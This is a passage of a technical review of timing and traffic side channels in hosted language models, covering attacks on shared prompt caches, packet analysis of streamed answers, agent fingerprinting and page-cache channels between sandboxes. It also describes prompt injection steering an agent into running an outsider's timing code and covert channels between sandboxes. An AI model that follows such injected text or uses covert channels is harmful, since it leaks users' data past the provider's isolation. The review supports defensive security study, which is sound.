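CacheSolidarity can also switch its protection off when the response times of hits and misses overlap so much that an attacker could hardly tell them apart, as happens on a busy server. The operator measures this overlap beforehand for different request rates and prompt lengths, and chooses the threshold above which protection switches off. In a ten-minute test, every attack failed at thresholds of about 60% and above, but some succeeded at lower ones. Protection was always on in the main performance tests.

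Sun and Xiao attacked the published code, also with protection always on. They measured success as the attacker's advantage, which is the share of cached texts that the attacker correctly calls cached minus the share of uncached texts that the attacker wrongly calls cached. A perfect attack scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The first hit on another customer's text gave an advantage of 0.98. The flags that the defence uses to record suspicious reuse were also a side channel. The victim's request could set a flag that shortened the attacker's later match, which let the attacker read the flags with an advantage of about 0.97.

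### Random delays and matched delays

A provider can delay its answers instead of changing the cache. Adding a random delay to each answer leaves the average time difference between cache hits and misses unchanged, so an attacker can still tell them apart by averaging more measurements.

In simulations, Addagada found that random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced one attack's success to below 1%. That result depends on how the simulated attacker analysed the timings. Cache hits took 5 milliseconds and misses took 50, a difference of more than twice the standard deviation of the delays. If the random delay is the only noise, an attacker who puts the cut-off halfway between the two would classify about 87% of single readings correctly. Averaging four readings would raise that to nearly 99%.

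A perfectly matched delay gives cache hits the same distribution of response times as real misses, so an attacker cannot tell them apart by timing, however many measurements they take. This is hard to achieve because the distribution for misses changes with server load and prompt length, and the provider cannot speed up an answer that is already too slow.

Matched delays also slow responses for ordinary users if they apply to everybody. Chu and colleagues cite a finding that caching can reduce time to first token by up to 73%, and they object that holding every hit until the slowest misses would have finished removes most of this gain. Mirage therefore delays answers only when somebody appears to be probing the cache.

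### Mirage: deciding when to delay

The system in *Mirage* looks for prompts that continue the same beginning in many different ways, because an attacker has to try many continuations to reconstruct a secret. The provider chooses which beginnings to watch, such as a template for medical consultations. On a private service, the provider can watch every prompt by default, since the check takes about 6 microseconds and does not by itself delay anyone.

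For each request, Mirage hashes the continuation, which is everything after the watched beginning. A continuation that it has not seen before adds 1 to a score, and an exact repeat adds nothing. An attacker therefore raises the score with every new guess, right or wrong. The score shrinks by 0.5% per second and is stored outside the cache, so flooding the cache does not erase it. At the default setting, the first new continuation passes without a delay. A second one soon afterwards raises the score above the threshold of 1, and Mirage then delays the answers to all requests with that beginning. A score of 2 takes 138 seconds to fall back to the threshold if no new continuations arrive.

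If all users shared one score, ordinary users would trigger the delays too. In a test of this setup, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, and their answers took 87 milliseconds instead of 25. Mirage is meant to keep a separate score for each authenticated user and a shared one for anonymous traffic. A simulation with separate scores produced no unnecessary delays. Under the counting rule, however, an attacker with several authenticated accounts gets an undelayed probe from each.

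An information-theoretic lower bound explains why a reconstruction needs many probes. Let H be the uncertainty about the secret in bits, M the number of values it could take, and C the most information, in bits, that one probe can reveal. After k probes, the attacker has learned at most kC bits. To name the secret with an error probability of at most ε, the attacker may have no more than h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1) bits of uncertainty left, a result known as Fano's inequality. Here h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The probes must supply the rest, so

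k ≥ [H − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)] / C

If all eight-digit account numbers are equally likely, H is log₂(10⁸), or 26.6 bits. If a probe reveals only whether there was a hit, C is at most 1, and an attacker who wants certainty needs at least 27 probes. Reaching that minimum requires each probe to rule out half of the remaining numbers. An attacker who can only test one complete number at a time would need about 50 million probes on average. If answers aren't delayed, a probe can reveal more than one bit, because the response time indicates the length of the match.

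The bound applies to reconstructing a secret, not to checking whether anyone has asked about a particular account. That check takes one probe, and Mirage does not delay the first probe by default. The paper's argument that this probe is unlikely to match a hard-to-guess secret is correct, but it doesn't cover someone who already knows which account to check. Providers can have Mirage delay the first probe too, but in a test with Llama-3-8B, this raised the median time to first token of a legitimate first request from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

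A patient attacker could also wait for the score to decay between guesses. Such an attack succeeded 76.5% of the time in a test where the score returned to zero before each guess, the victim's text stayed in the cache throughout, and the attacker's own guesses left no trace. *Mirage* calls this combination unrealistic, mainly because other traffic would push the victim's text out of the cache during the wait. The text is less certain to be pushed out at providers that keep entries for a long time, and Sun and Xiao found retention periods ranging from about five minutes to 24 hours.

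### Mirage: choosing the delay

To choose a delay, Mirage keeps recent times to first token for complete cache misses and fits a straight line to them, with a fixed overhead plus a time per token. It adds an allowance for slower misses and a safety margin to get a target time for a prompt of any length. The target is based on the 97th percentile, the time by which 97% of recent misses of that length would have finished. Mirage holds hits and faster misses until the target time and releases slower answers when they are ready.

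Drawing the delay from the whole distribution of recent misses would reduce the average delay from 35 milliseconds to 10, but it leaked more information about which requests were hits. The researchers trained a classifier to separate hits from misses using 20 timings of each candidate, and reported its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hit and a random miss in the right order (0.5 is chance). The classifier scored 0.96 with no defence, 0.67 with delays drawn from the whole distribution, and 0.53 with the fixed target. Misses in an attack required the model to process the whole prompt, so they were slower than typical recent misses, and some hits delayed to match a typical miss were still too fast.

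Mirage must delay every token of a streamed answer, not just the first. Suppose a cache hit produces its first token after 150 milliseconds and another every 30 milliseconds, and the target for the first token is 418 milliseconds. If the server delays only the first token, the next eight are ready by then and all nine arrive in a burst, which a genuine miss would not produce. Mirage calculates the delay once, here 268 milliseconds, and adds it to every token, so they arrive at 418, 448, 478 milliseconds and so on, with their original spacing. The spacing needs protection even without a burst. On an undefended server with Llama-3-8B, a classifier that saw only the gaps between tokens scored 0.90, compared with 0.53 under Mirage.

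The order in which SGLang returns answers can also reveal a cache hit, so Mirage groups simultaneous answers to prompts that share a suspicious prefix and releases them in random order.

The remaining gap between delayed hits and true misses limits how much each delayed probe can reveal. *Mirage* converts the score of 0.53 into a gap of 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, or at most 0.06 bits per probe, so an attacker needs at least 17 probes per bit. For the eight-digit number, with one free probe that reveals up to one bit, the minimum rises from 27 probes to 428. But the 0.06 came from the smallest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the classifiers scored up to 0.63, which converts to a gap of 0.26 and a minimum of about 100 probes. Some of that gap may be chance, because the reported score counts any deviation from 0.5 as a success. A better classifier could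 also find a larger gap, so neither gap is an upper limit on the leak.

### Tests of Mirage

The main security test applied three published attacks to three models, using 500 invented medical consultations assembled from public lists of names and medical questions. One attack guesses the next token from TTFT, one recovers a name and a medical condition from TTFT, and one guesses tokens from the order of the answers. The table gives each attack's success rate at the largest number of guesses it was allowed.

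| Model | Attack | No defence | Separate caches | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | Next token | 92.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| | Name and condition | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | Answer order | 68.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Next token | 33.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| | Name and condition | 34.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | Answer order | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion | Next token | 6.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
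| | Name and condition | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Answer order | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The server handled one request at a time, which favours the attacker because it makes timing differences easier to see. In a test with up to 16 requests in progress at once, the attacks based on answer order still failed and the timing classifiers still performed near chance.

Separate caches stopped the attacks about as well as Mirage did, so Mirage's advantage is that it slows the server less. On public prompts from 500 simulated users, Mirage kept the median TTFT within 1.5% of an undefended server's. Separate caches raised the median by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model, at one request per second. With Llama-3-8B and a heavier load of 24 requests per second, a server using Mirage completed about 1.6 times as many requests as one using separate caches, because it did not have to process the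 same text again for each customer.

### The time that a hit saves

A cache hit frees processor time even when the server delays the answer. The server uses that time to start the next request sooner, so every request queued behind the hit finishes earlier. Sun and Xiao tested whether an attacker could detect this even if the response to the probe revealed nothing. Their attacker sent ordinary requests just before and after the probe and observed when those requests finished. On idle vLLM and SGLang servers, the attacker's advantage was 0.96 to 0.99.

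They then added recorded traffic from a real service to a vLLM server. For texts of 256 tokens or more, the advantage stayed at 0.98 or higher up to half of the server's capacity. Under the same traffic, the probe's own TTFT gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. CacheSolidarity automatically turns protection off when TTFT no longer separates hits from misses, so it may do so while the queue still reveals the difference.

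The same reasoning applies to Mirage, although it was not tested. Mirage lets the processor work at full speed and delays only requests with a suspicious beginning. Unrelated requests from the attacker should therefore still finish early when queued behind a cache hit.

Adding a random delay to every answer does not solve this either. Each request behind the probe has the same time saving but gets its own random delay, so the attacker can average out the delays after a single probe. Reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 9 to 16 times the saving, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer.

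The attack shows whether a text is in the cache but does not reconstruct unknown text, and it works best when no other customer's request arrives during the short measurement. If the service spreads requests over several servers regardless of what each has cached, a single probe often reaches the wrong server. With four servers, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.11, but sending a probe to each server raised it to at least 0.34. Legitimate customers also lose much of the cache's benefit under this routing.

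Sun and Xiao also prove that the problem extends beyond these designs. If a customer can observe that other customers' cached text makes the service faster, the speed reveals something about what the others sent. A service with no leakage at all therefore cannot let a customer within ordinary rate limits benefit from other customers' text. The provider could still save energy, though not customers' time, by skipping the repeated work and holding every answer, including those queued behind a cache hit, until it would have appeared without sharing. It would also have to add further delay, because it cannot know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches wherever customers need isolation, and sharing only as an explicit option with its leakage stated.

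### Assumptions, costs and failures compared

Most of the performance figures below come from the developers of each system, who chose the models, the traffic and the settings of the competing defences. The percentages are not comparable across rows.

| Design | Security assumption | Effect on TTFT | Throughput or reuse | Failure cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | The provider can tell all customers apart | 2% to 39% above full sharing in Chu and colleagues' first tests; 44% to 46% above no defence in *Mirage* | No reuse between customers | Strangers behind one account |
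| SafeKV | The detector recognises sensitive text | 12% and 34% above full sharing on two large models | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Missed secrets; harmless documents whose use is revealing |
| CacheSolidarity | The attacker's first guess is wrong and the secret is not in the first block | Up to 30% below separate caches | Up to 70% more reuse than separate caches | Correct first guesses; secrets in the first block; readable flags |
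| Mirage | The provider watches the right beginnings and estimates misses accurately | Within 1.5% of no defence on public prompts; 418 instead of 151 milliseconds under attack with Llama-3-8B | About 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches at high load | Undelayed early probes; probably also requests queued behind a hit |

Separate caches slow answers much more when the server is busy. In another test in *Mirage*, 64 customers sent prompts with the same long beginning to a server running Llama-3-8B. At eight requests per second, the TTFT was 88 milliseconds with separate caches and 86 without any defence. At 16 requests per second, close to the server's limit, it was 1,858 milliseconds with separate caches, 611 with Mirage and 542 without a defence. A provider with spare capacity can therefore separate its customers' caches with little loss of speed, but one that runs its processors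 near their limit has to buy more of them or accept much slower answers.

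## What the rhythm of a streamed answer reveals

The attackers in the cache experiments were customers of the service who timed the answers to their own requests, but an eavesdropper on the network doesn't need an account. An internet provider, a government agency or somebody on the same wireless network can record the encrypted traffic between a user and a hosted model. They cannot read it, but its pattern depends partly on what the user asked and what the model answered.

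### What encryption leaves visible

Most services stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. The text travels in network packets, which web services encrypt with Transport Layer Security (TLS). TLS hides the text, but an eavesdropper can still see each packet's size and timing, and count the packets.

Packet size reveals the length of the text inside because modern TLS adds only a small, constant number of bytes. In an example from the network company Cloudflare, the packet with the token "Port" had a length of 95 and the next one, with "ug", had a length of 93. An eavesdropper could therefore work out the length of every token. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to turn these sequences of lengths back into sentences. Cloudflare reports that they could reconstruct 29% of answers and infer the topic of 55% under ideal conditions,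 but that accuracy varied widely in its own tests with other prompts and models.

Packet timing reveals how long the model took to generate each piece of the answer. The gap between successive pieces, called the inter-token latency, is usually tens of milliseconds, which is easy to measure across the internet. If each packet holds one token, the number of packets reveals the length of the answer. Length alone can be informative because, for example, a translation into one language may need more tokens than a translation into another.

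The size, number and timing of packets are not independent. If a server puts two tokens into one packet, that packet is larger, the answer takes one fewer packet, and the gaps between packets no longer match the gaps between tokens.

### Why some text arrives faster

A large model normally runs once for every token it produces. But it can check several proposed tokens in a single run, because it can evaluate their positions in parallel. Speculative decoding uses this to save time. A small, fast model drafts perhaps five tokens, and the large model checks them together. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own and discards the rest. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. The small model then drafts the next few tokens.

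Each round takes about the same time, but the number of tokens it yields depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft has k tokens. The expected number of tokens per round is

1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − α)

With five drafted tokens, a round yields 4.7 tokens on average if α is 0.9 and 2.0 if α is 0.5, so the easier text arrives more than twice as fast.

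Answers mix easy and hard passages, so the accepted and rejected drafts form a pattern. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, recorded the number of tokens per round for 50 medical questions, each asked twice. Two answers to the same question had a similarity of 0.9 to 1, where 1 means identical patterns, while answers to different questions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.8. If the server sends all the tokens from a round together, an eavesdropper sees the pattern in the packet sizes. If the server sends them separately, the pattern appears in the timing, because each round's tokens arrive in a quick burst followed by a pause.

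### Timing attacks on live services

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) first checked whether OpenAI's models produced easy text faster. They compared easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, with hard ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long for both, but the April 2024 version was twice as fast on the easy requests.

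Carlini and Nasr placed an eavesdropper between a client and the live service and trained a classifier on the gaps between packets. The client asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. With GPT-3.5, the classifier identified the request in 94.7% of cases, against 50% for guessing. With Claude 3 Opus, it was right only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the eavesdropper could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held. When Carlini and Nasr corrected the timings for this, accuracy rose to 100%. They did not test a classifier that used packet sizes alone.

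Telling two known requests apart is much easier than inferring the topic of an unknown conversation. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr used both timing and size to distinguish medical from programming questions, and were right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o. They identified which of ten languages an answer was written in 49% and 48% of the time, respectively. The classifiers can also go out of date. One trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month before its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The attack on Claude remained effective throughout the month.

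An attacker who can add text to the user's prompt can learn much more, even without seeing the reply. A dishonest developer might do this if their app sends users' questions to somebody else's model. In a laboratory test with open models, Carlini and Nasr hid a number in the prompt and added a yes-or-no question about its first digit. They looked for a wording to which the small model always answered "no", while the large model answered correctly. If the correct answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft, so the token after the answer came late. This delay revealed the answer 56% of the time with their first wording and 97% of the time after ten rounds of automatic rephrasing. The attacker could then go on to the next digit.

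### Timing compared with size

Packet sizes are often a stronger signal than packet timing. Wei and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B with speculative decoding on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client, and tried to tell which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, where guessing would succeed 2% of the time. With the model's randomness set low, packet sizes identified 77.6% of the questions and packet timing 14.4%. With more random answers, the figures fell to 24.0% and 4.8%. Wei and colleagues did not report a result for sizes and timing combined. Under a simulated heavy load, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4% and accuracy from sizes stayed at 77.6%, but the simulation changed only the time per round, so it could not have shown any effect on sizes.

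The eavesdropper in that test had practised on the same 50 questions. In local tests with three other forms of speculative decoding, an eavesdropper who had practised only on differently worded versions of the questions was right in 19% to 40% of cases. Making every token the same length still left accuracy above 50%, because a packet with three tokens was larger than a packet with one.

Speculative decoding can also expose the provider's own data. In one variant, the server drafts tokens by copying them from a store of earlier texts. Tokens that arrive together must therefore be in the store, and a user can collect them by observing which tokens arrive together. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations.

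The largest comparison of timing and size on live services is in *Whisper Leak*, by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025). They studied whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from ordinary traffic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions not used in training.

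They scored each classifier by its average precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and the average covers all levels of recall, the share of target conversations that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The table shows results for a recurrent neural network, one of their three types of classifier.

| Model and provider | Size alone | Timing alone | Both |
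|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, from Microsoft | 81.3% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |
| Mean of all 28 | 89.4% | 71.1% | 90.4% |

Timing added nothing when sizes alone identified the topic almost perfectly. When sizes revealed less, as with Claude 3 Haiku, timing was about as informative as sizes, and combining them was clearly better. The two results for GPT-4o mini show that the leak depends on how a provider serves a model as well as on the model itself. Adding timing could also lower the classifier's score, which fell from 97.8% with sizes alone to 76.3% with both for a small Llama model.

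McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a single false alarm. This projection is fragile. Their percentages are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, and in a test that small, one false alarm would have reduced the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to 4.5%. They advise caution about the projection, but they also found that their classifiers kept improving with more training data.

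Packet timing can reveal more than packet size when the network adds little noise. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server and recorded the traffic before it could cross the internet. They tried to use only the answer's packets to identify which of six types of request a user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code. Accuracy was 49.1% with packet sizes, 55.4% with timing and 67.4% with all the answer's features, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

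They also identified which of the ten models was answering, which could help an attacker choose a method that works on that model. Size was more informative than timing for this task, scoring 87.8% against 66.5%, and all features together scored 95.7%.

### What agents give away

An AI agent calls a model many times during a task and uses tools between calls. An eavesdropper can see when each call begins and ends, and the pauses while a tool runs. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. From the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, they identified the type of task about 86% of the time. Using only the timing and order of the traffic, with no size information, they were still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

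A classifier that saw only one agent's traffic identified the team's task in 66.5% of cases when the agents communicated freely, and in 78.0% when a central planner directed them. But a classifier trained on one arrangement was right only 52% of the time on the other. All the agents used the same small model on a local server, so real deployments would vary more.

Traffic can also reveal which agent a person uses. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a system called AgentPrint identifies the agent with an F1 score of 0.866. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

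A website that an agent visits can collect more information than an eavesdropper, because it can record the agent's actions. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, all through the same browser-control program. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the times between them. The F1 score for identifying the model from these records was 0.96 for the most recognisable model and averaged between 0.73 and 0.79 across all models, depending on the set of tasks. Guessing would give about 0.07.

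Timing was the most informative part of these records. In a smaller test with three models, each run on two serving programs, a classifier trained on both programs scored 0.93 to 0.94 with timing alone, 0.71 to 0.74 with actions alone, and 0.94 to 0.97 with timing and actions together.

Random delays between actions are an obvious defence, but they worked well only against a classifier trained on records without delays, whose performance fell sharply as the delays grew. When Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on delayed records, its performance largely recovered on all four sets of tasks. The retrained classifier relied more on where the agent clicked, which keys it pressed and how often it followed links, as well as on the remaining variation in timing. Fitting the classifier to all 14 models took about three seconds. Collecting labelled examples is harder for an attacker,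 and took the researchers about three days for all their experiments.

Telling every agent to follow the same browsing procedure failed in the same way. In a test with four models, it reduced the classifier's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining the classifier raised the score to 0.96. Changing the browser-control program was more disruptive. Classifiers trained on one program performed close to chance on another, though training on examples from both brought scores back up to between 0.74 and 0.81.

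An eavesdropper cannot see clicks or individual keystrokes in encrypted traffic, so random delays may offer more protection on the network than they did on these websites. Even so, testing against a classifier trained without the defence will overstate how well the defence works.

### Hiding the pattern

Most of the ways a provider can disguise the traffic hide only part of the pattern. The delays that imitate a cache miss don't help here, because they postpone the whole answer without changing the time between its tokens.

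| Defence | What it hides | What stays visible | Added delay | Added traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact size of each piece | Timing and number of packets | Almost none | 5 to 8.7 times the original text |
| Padding to a constant size | All differences in size | Timing and number of packets | Almost none | 230 times the original text |
| Batching | The sizes and gaps of individual tokens | The size and timing of each batch | Grows with the batch | None |
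| Injected packets | Part of the size, timing and number | A weaker version of all three | None | 2 to 3 times the total traffic |
| Fixed-rate release | The gaps between tokens | Sizes, unless padded, and the length of the answer | Depends on the rate | Depends on the rate |

Cloudflare streams each token inside a small data object, and in 2024 it added a field to that object containing a random number of characters. Customers did not have to change their software. This padding disguises the length of each token, but it doesn't affect when the token leaves the server, and an eavesdropper can still count the packets.

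McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of similar padding on GPT-4o mini from Microsoft. The score of a classifier using both timing and size fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They attribute the remaining leak to timing and to the total size of the answer, since the random padding partly averages out over many tokens. They judged that the attack was probably no longer a practical risk at that level, though better methods could change this.

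Wei and colleagues tested padding against an eavesdropper who used only packet sizes. Adding up to 48 random bytes to each packet reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy almost to chance for two forms of speculative decoding, but with a third, the eavesdropper still identified the right question in 27% to 34% of cases. Padding every packet's text to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to chance for all three, but increased the amount of text sent 230-fold. If each packet also has a 150-byte wrapper, like the ones around Claude's tokens, total traffic grows about eightfold.

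In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models. GPT-4o mini was an exception they could not explain: the attack's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Services that already sent tokens in groups also leaked. The best attacks scored 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which averaged 6 tokens per message, and 83.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which averaged 55.

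Batching makes the text appear in bursts. At 30 milliseconds per token, the first token in a batch of five waits 120 milliseconds for the others, and in a batch of 55 it waits 1.6 seconds. If the server holds back the whole answer, the user loses the benefit of streaming, and an eavesdropper can still see how long the answer is and how long it took.

A server can inject fake packets of realistic size into the stream at random moments without delaying the real tokens. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this defense. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the attack's score fell from 98.2% to 93.8% using packet sizes alone, from 79.6% to 75.9% using timing alone, and from 98.1% to 93.3% using both. The size-only score fell much further for Grok 3 mini, from 90.0% to 72.1%. The timing-only scores for Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed.

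With fixed-rate release, the server sends one message at regular intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest. The gaps between messages then no longer depend on the text. Carlini and Nasr calculated that one message every 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%. One message every 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% but delay the answer by 4 to 13 milliseconds per token. If these delays accumulate, a 500-token answer finishes 2 to 6.5 seconds late.

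Of these defences, only fixed-rate release removes the rhythm completely. It works fully only if all messages, including the empty ones, are the same size. The server must also keep sending empty messages after the answer ends, or an eavesdropper can still tell how long the answer was.

### What providers have deployed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and described the responses that November. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, as Cloudflare had done for its own models and those customers reach through its gateway. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in groups, probably for efficiency rather than defence. Some providers declined to make changes, and several never replied.

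Some of these providers may have changed their services since then. But McDonald and Bar Or did not mention any provider that releases tokens at a fixed rate, and random padding does not hide the timing of a streamed answer.

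## What code in a tool sandbox can learn from timing

Code in a tool sandbox runs on one of the provider's machines, where other programs can speed up or slow down its file reads and memory accesses. An eavesdropper on the network sees only the traffic that leaves those machines.

### How hostile code gets into a sandbox

AI agents run code that the model has just written, scripts from package registries, and third-party plugins. Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock* that one task may start such programs dozens of times a minute. A provider that hosts many agents usually runs their sandboxes on a shared pool of servers, so one customer's script can run on the same server as another's.

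The simplest attacker is another customer, who pays for a sandbox and runs a timing program in it. This attacker can choose when to measure, try again on a different server and read the results directly.

An outsider without an account can get code into somebody else's sandbox through prompt injection. The outsider hides instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user, then write or download the outsider's program and run it. The outsider can't choose which server the program runs on and still has to get the results out. As a precaution, Wang and Zheng discuss splitting a task into stages so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access. But if the outsider also rents a sandbox on the same server, the programs in the two sandboxes may be able to communicate through a covert channel.

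*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to running agents on Kubernetes, recommends a fresh sandbox for each session. This prevents one user's files from reaching the next user, but the new sandbox may still share a processor and disk with other sandboxes.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the host's files, processes and network. All containers on a server use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel bug can let a program escape. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This second kernel handles most system calls itself, which slows some programs. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, as the strongest isolation option that still starts fast enough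 to give every job its own machine. The agent sandbox service E2B uses Firecracker.

A language runtime, such as a JavaScript engine, can run several customers' programs in one operating-system process and rely on the language to keep them apart. Cloudflare Workers uses this design, and researchers have demonstrated a timing attack on it.

| Sandbox | What each tenant has separately | What tenants may still share |
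|---|---|---|
| Container | A view of files, processes and the network | The host kernel, its disk cache, processor caches, memory, storage and accelerators |
| gVisor | A kernel that handles most system calls | The host's disk cache and all the hardware |
| MicroVM | A complete kernel and virtual devices | All the hardware, and the host's disk cache in some configurations |
| Language runtime | Variables and objects within a program | The process itself and everything beneath it |

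Wang and Zheng give start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for Docker containers, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, so a provider doesn't have to accept slower starts to get stronger isolation. But stronger isolation mainly makes the sandbox harder to escape, and doesn't give each tenant a separate processor or disk.

### Leaks through the disk cache

Linux keeps recently read parts of files, in units called pages, in a area of main memory called the page cache so that the next read doesn't have to wait for the disk. It identifies a cached page by the file it belongs to, regardless of which program read it. Two containers that start from the same image, the template with their common files, can therefore speed up each other's reads.

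Earlier attacks used a kernel function that reported which pages were in memory, and Linux has since restricted it. In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether timing alone would reveal the same information across stronger sandboxes. Their attacker runs on the victim's server without administrator rights and cannot see the victim's memory or alter the host. The attacker can read the same underlying files as the victim, has a precise clock, and can either push old pages out of the cache by using a lot of memory or wait for other programs to do so.

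One experiment timed how long a sandbox took to read a page, first after the cache was cleared (a cold read) and then after a second sandbox had read the same page (a primed read). If primed reads are faster, code in the first sandbox can detect that the second sandbox has used the page.

The first experiment covered Docker, two versions of gVisor, Kata Containers with two virtual machine programs, and ordinary virtual machines. One gVisor version, systrap, intercepts system calls in software, while the other, KVM, uses the processor's virtualization features. Kata Containers runs each container in a microVM, and in this experiment the microVMs read their files from a shared host directory. The researchers took 10,000 readings of each kind in each environment. Primed reads were generally faster in every environment except a virtual machine whose disk setting bypassed the host's page cache.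 The same virtual machine leaked when its disk used the cache.

In the second experiment, Kata gave each microVM a virtual disk instead of a shared directory. The disks stored their data either in ordinary host files, which Linux presented as disks through loop devices, or on a dedicated physical device. The researchers also tested the loop devices with direct I/O, which makes reads bypass the host's page cache. The table shows the average cold time divided by the average primed time, from 200 readings of each kind. A ratio near 1 means the attacker learns little or nothing.

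| Virtual machine program | Host file, normal caching | Host file, direct I/O | Dedicated device |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | 1.81 and 1.70 | 0.89 and 0.79 | 0.96 and 1.03 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2.84 and 2.61 | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.99 and 0.89 |
| Firecracker | 1.79 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

Where there are two figures, the first was measured with direct I/O also switched on in the virtual machine program and the second with it off. That setting made little difference while the underlying loop device still used the host's cache, so an operator who changes only the virtual machine's setting may leave the leak open.

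Under Firecracker with normal caching, the average read took 551,400 processor cycles when cold and 308,100 when primed. At the processor's nominal 2.3 GHz, the difference is about 106 microseconds, roughly a thousand times the delay of a processor-cache miss. The ratio of 1.03 with direct I/O is well within the scatter of the results. Some other averages differed by up to about 20% in the opposite direction, with primed reads slower than cold ones, which a cache effect would not produce. This scatter suggests that 200 readings are too few to rule out a small leak.

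### Sending messages and recognising activity

Abudraham and colleagues next tested how reliably two cooperating sandboxes could communicate this way. The sender read one of two pages to signal a 0 or a 1, and the receiver timed both. Docker carried 478 bits per second without errors. gVisor's KVM version carried 357 bits per second with 0.06% errors, and its systrap version carried 291 with 2% errors. Even the slowest channel would transfer a 128-bit encryption key in under half a second. This test used a different computer with a hard disk, which makes uncached reads especially slow, and it did not include microVMs.

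They then tried to recognise the actions of an uncooperative victim, a WordPress website with a MySQL database. The attacker timed reads of selected pages of the database program's own file. Different actions on the website run different parts of that program and so bring different pages into memory. The researchers recorded 30 examples of each of six actions, such as logging in or publishing a post, and tested the attack on 50 more of each.

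With gVisor's systrap version, the attacker identified the action 97.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. With the KVM version, accuracy averaged 49.7%, ranging from 100% for logging out and publishing a post to 0% for adding a user. In a Docker test, the attacker reached 99.7%, but there it could query the kernel to find out which pages were cached and use administrator rights to clear the cache.

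The set-up of the gVisor tests also made the attack easier. The researchers restarted the website's containers before every action, and they ran the program that pushed old pages out of memory in an ordinary container, outside gVisor. On a live server, an attacker would have to distinguish one action from other recent activity that used the same pages. Agent sandboxes could leak in a similar way, because many start from the same image and load only the libraries they need, but the researchers did not test one.

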